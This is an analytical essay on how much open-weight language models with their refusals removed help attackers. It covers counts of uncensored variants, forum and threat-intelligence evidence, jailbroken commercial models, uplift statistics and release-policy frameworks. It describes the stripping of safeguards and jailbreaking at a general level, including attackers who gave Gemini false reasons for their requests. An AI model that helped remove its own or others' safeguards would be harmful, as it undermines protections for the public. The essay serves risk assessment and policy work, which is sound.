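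Researchers can manage with fewer people if they measure something more common than complete success, such as the number of steps finished or the score of a written plan. This let Anthropic find a significant difference between groups of 12 and 6 people. But a better score may not bring an attacker any closer to causing harm, because a protocol with four critical failures will fail, just like one with seven.

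## Checking the estimate against real misuse

Published investigations of cybercrime mostly describe jailbroken commercial models, stolen access, and open models that may or may not have been altered. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are easy to find online, so if they gave attackers a large advantage, attackers should be using them and investigators should be finding them. This suggests that these models have not yet given most criminals a large advantage over the alternatives, but the evidence is weak because investigators would miss many cases.

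### Why investigators may miss a variant

Providers of closed models can study misuse because they keep records of it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the users' actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Nobody has such records for a variant running on a private machine. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. The 832 accounts also exclude those with too little detail to classify.

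After an attack, investigators may have only a phishing message, a malicious program or a record of network traffic. A variant, a jailbroken original or a person could have produced any of these. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out a model's ancestry from its weights, but investigators need the attacker's copy to use them. Some methods add a hidden mark to the text as the model generates it, but users who run the model themselves can turn that off.

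Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers use variants in 20% of AI-assisted attacks and investigators identify the variant in 5% of those cases. In 100 investigations of AI-assisted attacks, they would expect to identify one variant, and there would be a 37% chance of identifying none. Finding no variants would therefore be poor evidence that attackers were not using them.

### How many altered models there are

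10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most recent count. The team searched a large public hosting site for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 original variants, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Production rose from about 89 new variants a month to about 338 after November 2025, when someone released a tool that automated removing refusals. The number of people or groups making variants grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

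*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2.67 million public models on the site at the end of February 2026, so the altered variants, copies and merged models that 10a Labs found make up less than 0.5% of the total. About 41% of the entries have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. Many small variants may be less dangerous than one variant of a very capable model.

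The count is also approximate. An AI model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements. The search covered only one model-hosting site, so it missed private copies and copies on other sites.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked more broadly for any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone had removed them. The researchers started with known examples, traced the links between models and training data, and found 11,598 "uncensored" models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. However, seven of the ten most downloaded were developers' original releases, including several base models. Those seven account for about 40% of all downloads, so the total greatly overstates demand for safety-removed variants.

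Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person or automated system can download the same file many times, and someone who downloads it once can share it with others.

Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the altered models they had identified on 55 harmful requests. These models answered 69% of the requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. For requests about malicious software, the figures were 89% and 30%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They still suggest that someone who picks an altered model at random may get one that refuses some requests.

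### What people build with them

Most of these models do not seem intended for serious attacks. Lin and colleagues examined how developers described the models and found that about 44% were for unrestricted answers in general, about 30% were for sexual role-play, and fewer than 4% were for offensive cybersecurity. These descriptions show what developers intended, but a general-purpose model can also help an attacker.

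10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. This category included projects designed for hacking, fraud or malicious software, as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues had reviewed 229 projects by hand and judged 14 of them (6%) to be designed for malicious services, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The studies cover different periods and use different definitions, and 10a Labs again relied on an AI classifier. A project's existence also does not show that anyone used it to commit a crime.

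Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of variants available. 10a Labs found that growth in new projects sped up in mid-2025, months before the surge in new variants. The faster growth coincided with improvements to a service that makes models simple to install. People may therefore choose a variant because it is convenient, even if another model would give better answers.

### What criminals appear to use

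Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 about the models they had identified. Twenty of these promoted finished applications, and most of the others explained how to build one. They searched by model name, so they would have missed sellers who hid which model they were using.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals adopt AI, supports the view that altered models played a small part. It describes earlier research on 160 forum threads, in which criminals mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream tools and had little success with custom-made criminal products, and its own findings were similar. The study also warns that what researchers can do in a well-equipped laboratory may not be practical or profitable for criminals.

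Advertisements can give a misleading picture of what criminals use. In February 2026, Google reported that one underground service claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The security company Rapid7 found that most products in this market were repackaged existing models, including jailbroken commercial services and fine-tuned open-weight models. At the cheap end, criminals often used free tools and stolen access to legitimate services. Sophos, another security company, described AI tools advertised on crime forums but did not verify what they could do.

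An earlier Google report describes attackers who persuaded its Gemini model to help by giving false reasons for their requests. People who can get useful answers this way have less need for a variant with its safeguards removed. But Google sees more of what attackers do with Gemini than with other models. The later *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, also draws on investigations of attacks on other organisations, which can reveal activity that does not involve Google's products.

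Open models have become more useful to attackers since the earlier forum studies. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open models' hacking ability was approaching that of the leading closed models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson's CyberScoop article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

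The announcement shows that attackers now use open models in real attacks, but not that they needed models with refusals removed. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome. Attackers could often start a new session and try again. A variant without refusals would save them a few attempts, so its uplift over the aligned original could be small even if the model was very useful.

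*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but also easy to detect. These advantages can increase the total harm even if each attack is no more likely to succeed, because attackers can make more attempts.

The clearest evidence of harm from altered open-weight models comes from images. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, and conclude that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material with AI. Because the image itself is the harm, investigators do not have to work out whether a model's advice led to a later crime. But altering an image model can give it new abilities as well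 as remove safeguards. The evidence therefore shows that people misuse altered open models on a large scale, but not how much removing refusals from a language model would help an attacker.

### How much help unaltered models already give

An attacker may have little reason to look for a variant without safeguards if the aligned original often answers. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorist use of the internet, tested this in 2026 with a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The questions covered 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified.

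Each test was a single written question, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The testers asked for the same help while stating a harmful purpose, a research purpose, or no particular purpose. They also used automated web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, and judged how much more the model provided.

Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond that. The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the danger or began to refuse but supplied the content anyway. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that claimed a research purpose.

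Two of the 27 models were variants with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Their answers raise the overall average, but not enough to explain the result. If each model answered the same number of questions and every answer from the two variants was helpful, the other 25 models would still have given meaningful help in more than a quarter of their answers.

Attackers can therefore get some help even from the aligned original. An evaluator who tests it only with openly malicious requests will overstate what removal adds, because a real attacker can hide their purpose. The variant with 89% compliance is 72 percentage points above the average for openly harmful requests, but 47 points above the average for requests that claimed a research purpose. These figures come from different groups of models, so they show how the choice of baseline changes the result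 but do not measure any one model's safety gap.

Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running operations autonomously. A variant may therefore add much more help with one part of a plot than with another. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound because the testers never followed up on a refusal.

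### What use can and cannot prove

Finding a variant on an attacker's computer does not show that the attack would have failed without it. The invented attacker in the earlier comparison of baselines succeeds in 40% of attempts with the variant and 36% with the best other available model. In 1,000 attempts, that attacker would succeed about 400 times with the variant and about 360 times with the other model. Investigators might find the variant in all 400 successful attacks, but it would account for only about 40 of them.

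The same problem affects reports of AI use in general. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that people planning violence use AI, but not how many of the attacks or deaths would have happened without it.

Comparing attackers who use variants with those who do not can also mislead, because skilled attackers may be more likely to choose a variant. Suppose experts succeed in 60% of attempts and novices in 10%, whichever model they use. If experts make up 80% of variant users but only 20% of other attackers, variant users will succeed in 50% of attempts and the others in 20%. The variant would appear to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points even though it made no difference.

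Complete records from seized devices would provide better evidence. They would need to show which models the attacker tried, which requests each model refused, what the version without safeguards answered, and whether the attacker used the answer. The evidence would be strongest if an attacker was stuck on a step, failed to get help elsewhere, and then completed it by following that version's advice.

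Researchers could then put the same questions to the aligned original, with and without jailbreaks, and to other models available at the time. The variant probably added little if experts judged the answers equally useful, but it probably mattered if it alone gave correct help with a step the attacker could not otherwise complete. The test would have to include follow-up questions, since a person using another model might have reached the same answer by a different route. Investigators would also need records of failed attempts, because studying only successful attacks leaves out people whom a variant misled or failed to help.

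Researchers could look for evidence in attack trends without access to individual devices. When a capable new variant appears, they could check whether the attacks it should help with become more common or more successful, compared with attacks it should not affect. The rise the NCSC has seen since September 2026 is not enough on its own to show a variant's effect, because better models, new hacking software and wider access to both could all have contributed.

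Providers of closed models could also track what happens after they ban an attacker. If the same campaign continues at a similar pace, the attacker had a good alternative, such as a variant, another provider or their own skill. If it slows or stops, the lost model probably mattered, and it would be worth checking whether campaigns recover once a comparable open-weight variant becomes available.

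## Using the estimate in a release decision

Evidence of real misuse appears only after a model's weights are public, when the developer can no longer take them back. The developer therefore has to decide whether to publish based on tests of the model with its safeguards removed, and allow for what those tests may have missed.

### Turning a test result into a figure for the decision

In a hypothetical case, an attacker with only the internet succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts, and a developer has decided not to publish any model that would raise this above 25%. In the developer's tests, people succeed in 12% of attempts with the aligned original and 22% with a variant whose safeguards have been removed. The developer should compare the 22% with its limit, because attackers can make such a variant themselves or download one.

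The true rate may be higher. With 400 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so the upper end is about 26%, just over the limit. Attackers will also learn to get more out of the model after its release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do and commits OpenAI to reassessing its tests as techniques improve. For an open-weight model, a worrying reassessment comes too late, so the developer has to allow for later improvement before release. An allowance of 3 points would raise the upper end to about 29%.

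There is no established method for choosing that allowance. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss gives a rough idea of its size for one model in 2025, and later training methods could add more. But the allowance doesn't have to cover decades of progress, because most attackers will probably switch models once a better one comes out.

Using the upper end also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. If people succeed with a variant in 18% of 400 attempts, the upper end is about 22%, and the model stays just under the limit even with 3 points added. With 100 attempts, the upper end is 25.5%, and the developer would have to hold back the same model.

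The right limit depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and a model adds 4 percentage points to their chance of success, which means 0.8 extra successes a year. If each success is a fraud that costs $50,000, the model adds $40,000 of damage a year, and the benefits of releasing it could easily be greater. If each success kills 1,000 people, the model adds 800 deaths a year. OpenAI applies its framework only to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

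The benefits of a release are harder to quantify than the expected damage. Casper and colleagues mention wider research and less concentrated power, and give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A developer has to use judgement to weigh these benefits against the expected damage.

### Whether only the increase should count

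Some people argue that a developer should consider only marginal risk, since withholding a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have protects nobody. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, is a possible example. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Ergo scored 323 on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public since 4 November, scored 337. If dangerous ability rises with general ability, an attacker looking for the most capable open-weight model already had a better one, and Amazon would have protected few people by withholding Ergo.

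An absolute limit can also seem unfair. It restricts whichever developer releases last, even if earlier releases created most of the danger. Applied strictly, it would block a model weaker than several that anyone can already download.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. But that seems at least as good a reason for an absolute limit, since a developer who can't correct a mistake needs a wider margin of safety.

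A developer who measures the marginal risk of a release against the best available model should measure its benefits the same way. If existing open-weight models already help attackers as much as the new model would, they probably help honest users about as much too. The marginal benefit may then be a lower running cost, a more permissive licence or better performance in some harmless field.

The main argument for an absolute limit is that small increases add up. In the earlier series of five open-weight models, each model adds 4 points to the same attacker's chance of success, so together they add 20. A 25% limit allows an increase of only 15 points over the attacker's chance with the internet alone.

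| Release | Chance of success with the variant | Gain over the last best open model | Gain over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

If every developer accepts marginal gains of up to 5 points, all five models are released, and together they add 20 points. Under the 15-point limit on the combined gain, the fourth model would not be released. A developer who uses the upper end of the interval from a 400-attempt test would already hold back the third.

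Wallace and colleagues warn in the gpt-oss study that a series of open releases could gradually reach "High" or "Critical" capability without any single release being a clear step up. "Critical" is the more dangerous of the two levels in OpenAI's framework.

The problem is worst when one company makes all five models, because each of its releases becomes the excuse for the next. A company can avoid this by leaving its own models out of the baseline. Its fourth model would then show a gain of 16 points. The rule would change nothing if each model came from a different company.

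Suppose instead that the fourth developer withholds its model to stay within the limit. The fifth model must then be compared with the third, and its gain of 8 points also fails the 5-point marginal test. One refusal can therefore make the marginal test harder for the next developer to pass. If the fifth developer publishes anyway, attackers' success rate reaches 30%, and the fourth developer has only delayed the increase. With 20 attempts a year and six months between the two releases, withholding 4 points of uplift prevents 0.4 successes on average. The delay would achieve very little against ordinary fraud, but it could be well worth it for an attack that kills thousands, and it would give defenders six more months to prepare.

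Marginal risk is more useful than total risk for estimating what one developer can prevent by withholding one model. But it is a poor guide to whether the total risk has become unacceptable, so a developer who relies on it alone has no point at which to stop releasing models. An absolute limit on risk provides that point, but it protects people for long only if most developers capable of making such a model follow it, either voluntarily or because governments require them to.

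### When the alternative is a jailbroken closed model

A developer may argue that its open-weight model gives attackers nothing new because they can already jailbreak a better closed one. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it tested gpt-oss against a helpful-only version of o3. The comparison shows fairly well what each model can do on the day of the test, but the closed model may not stay available to attackers.

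The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that a jailbreak leaves a model's safeguards in place. The provider can therefore still repair them, but nobody can repair the safeguards of a downloaded variant.

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 20% of attempts with the best existing open-weight model, 28% with a variant of the new model, and 30% with a jailbroken closed model. While the jailbreak works, the new variant adds nothing. If the provider blocks the jailbreak after three months and no other appears, the variant adds 8 percentage points from then on, which averages 7 points over the first two years. An evaluator who compared them only on release day would have reported no gain.

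Providers rarely block every jailbreak, since attackers keep finding new ones. If a working jailbreak is available half the time, the variant's average uplift is 4 points. A fair estimate therefore needs to account for how often attackers will have one during the life of the open-weight model. The model's developer has an interest in assuming that they always will. Also publishing the uplift over the best open-weight model would show how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

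The best existing open-weight model is a more durable baseline because anyone who has downloaded its weights can keep using them. Evaluators may not need to remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused no requests in the SaferAI test that The Next Web reported, so evaluators can use it as released for similar tasks.

### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, according to the most recent estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

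These figures grow each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the gap has not closed steadily since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

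In cybersecurity the gap seems to be wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported this result on 23 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap may have narrowed since. In July, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A developer who needs a baseline for cyberattacks should use these figures rather than the three-month gap in general ability.

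While open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a working jailbreak of a closed model will often be the strongest alternative an attacker has, and almost any open-weight model will look harmless by comparison. The best open-weight model also keeps improving, so an evaluation soon goes out of date. A developer that chose its open-weight baseline in October and published in December would have missed Kimi K3.1 Pro and overstated its own model's uplift.

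The lag also gives a rough forecast of when open-weight models will reach a dangerous level. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, one could match Astra between January and April 2027.

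This date is uncertain. The estimates describe scores on sets of tests, and a model can match another's average without matching the other's best skill. They also start from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, which would put the date somewhat later than starting from OpenAI's announcement. Still, the forecast date is near enough that developers of leading open-weight models should already be deciding what they would do if their next model reached that level.

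### Release in stages, withholding and changing the data

A developer unsure about publishing the weights can offer partial access first. Casper and colleagues describe beta tests and gated releases, in which a small group uses the model before it is made fully open. A developer can also start with a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using such a service as a trial would usually avoid restricting the training examples, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their training examples.

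A trial of this kind can reveal uses that the evaluators had not thought of, while the developer can still change its plans. But a patient attacker who knows that the developer is watching may wait until the weights are released, so a trial that finds no serious misuse is only weak evidence that a full release would be safe.

Other forms of partial access withhold something essential from users. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers do not yet know how hard this would be for a large model. Sending data between the user's machine and the developer's also slows the model down.

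Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which is impractical for many developers. With homomorphic encryption, the developer publishes an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, so the developer still controls its use. Current homomorphic encryption systems handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the larger gpt-oss model has. Beta tests and monitored services are therefore more realistic release stages for a frontier model.

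The developer should decide before a trial begins which findings would stop the full release. Once it has announced a date and customers have made plans, it will be under pressure to explain away a bad result.

A developer that withholds the weights can still offer the model as a monitored service, which preserves many of the benefits for ordinary users. Researchers who need to examine or alter the weights lose more, though the developer could give some of them access under tight security. The developer can also publish the weights later, if better open-weight models have come out or defences have improved.

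The remaining option is to change what the model learns by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data. This has held up better against tampering than safeguards that developers add afterwards, but it is difficult to use as a late correction. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that a filter is poor until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of the finished model's dangerous ability before pretraining starts.

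The Counterfactual also suggests "alignment pretraining", which adds text about AI systems behaving well to the training data. In one study, this reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect lasted through ordinary post-training. But that study measured how a model behaves of its own accord. It did not establish that the model would still refuse harmful requests after an attacker retrained it, so a developer could not rely on the result to justify releasing a dangerous model.

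### What rules and frameworks require

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It assessed their marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting the models of the time. That conclusion depended on how capable those models were, and it is now more than two years old.

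OpenAI's framework is more specific about testing. For each model, the company tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights. If a model is already available as a service, publishing its weights counts as a significant change, which can require a new assessment.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches it by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide. That baseline does not rise when a rival publishes a more capable model, so the threshold avoids the problem of successive releases. In the invented series, the fourth model would still show a gain of 16 points.

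A model at "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI can deploy it. OpenAI lists three kinds of evidence that safeguards against malicious users are good enough: the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches abusers in time, or only trusted people have access. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and OpenAI can't monitor use or restrict access once it publishes them. The framework does not forbid an open release at "High", but OpenAI would find it very hard to justify one on these grounds.

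When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other developers' models already create. If another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

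Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when OpenAI introduced the new version. OpenAI defends it by arguing that a rival's unprotected model limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk to the world. This is the argument from marginal risk, with conditions meant to prevent a race to the bottom. However, a series of small relaxations could each pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the risk, even if together they do, just as a series of small releases can.

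The provision would do little to justify publishing the weights of a "High" model. If a rival had already published an equally dangerous model, OpenAI's safeguards would have to be more protective than the rival's even after attackers had removed the refusals from both. Refusal training would not meet that condition, though filtering the training data might.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it assessed Astra two weeks later.

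Other developers also take their rivals into account. Microsoft's baseline rises as the available open-weight models improve. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse and colleagues addresses open releases most directly. It calls for tests after adversarial fine-tuning and accounts for what is already available elsewhere.

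The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to test them with at least as much elicitation effort as a realistic attacker would make, and to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. If the developer of a closed model never makes such a version, it has none to share. Evaluators can make their own from an open-weight model, but only after the release unless the developer shares the weights early.

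California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer, but its definition of catastrophic risk sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a public source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore argue that its model's answers add no risk under this definition by pointing to a library or a website, but not by pointing to another company's model.
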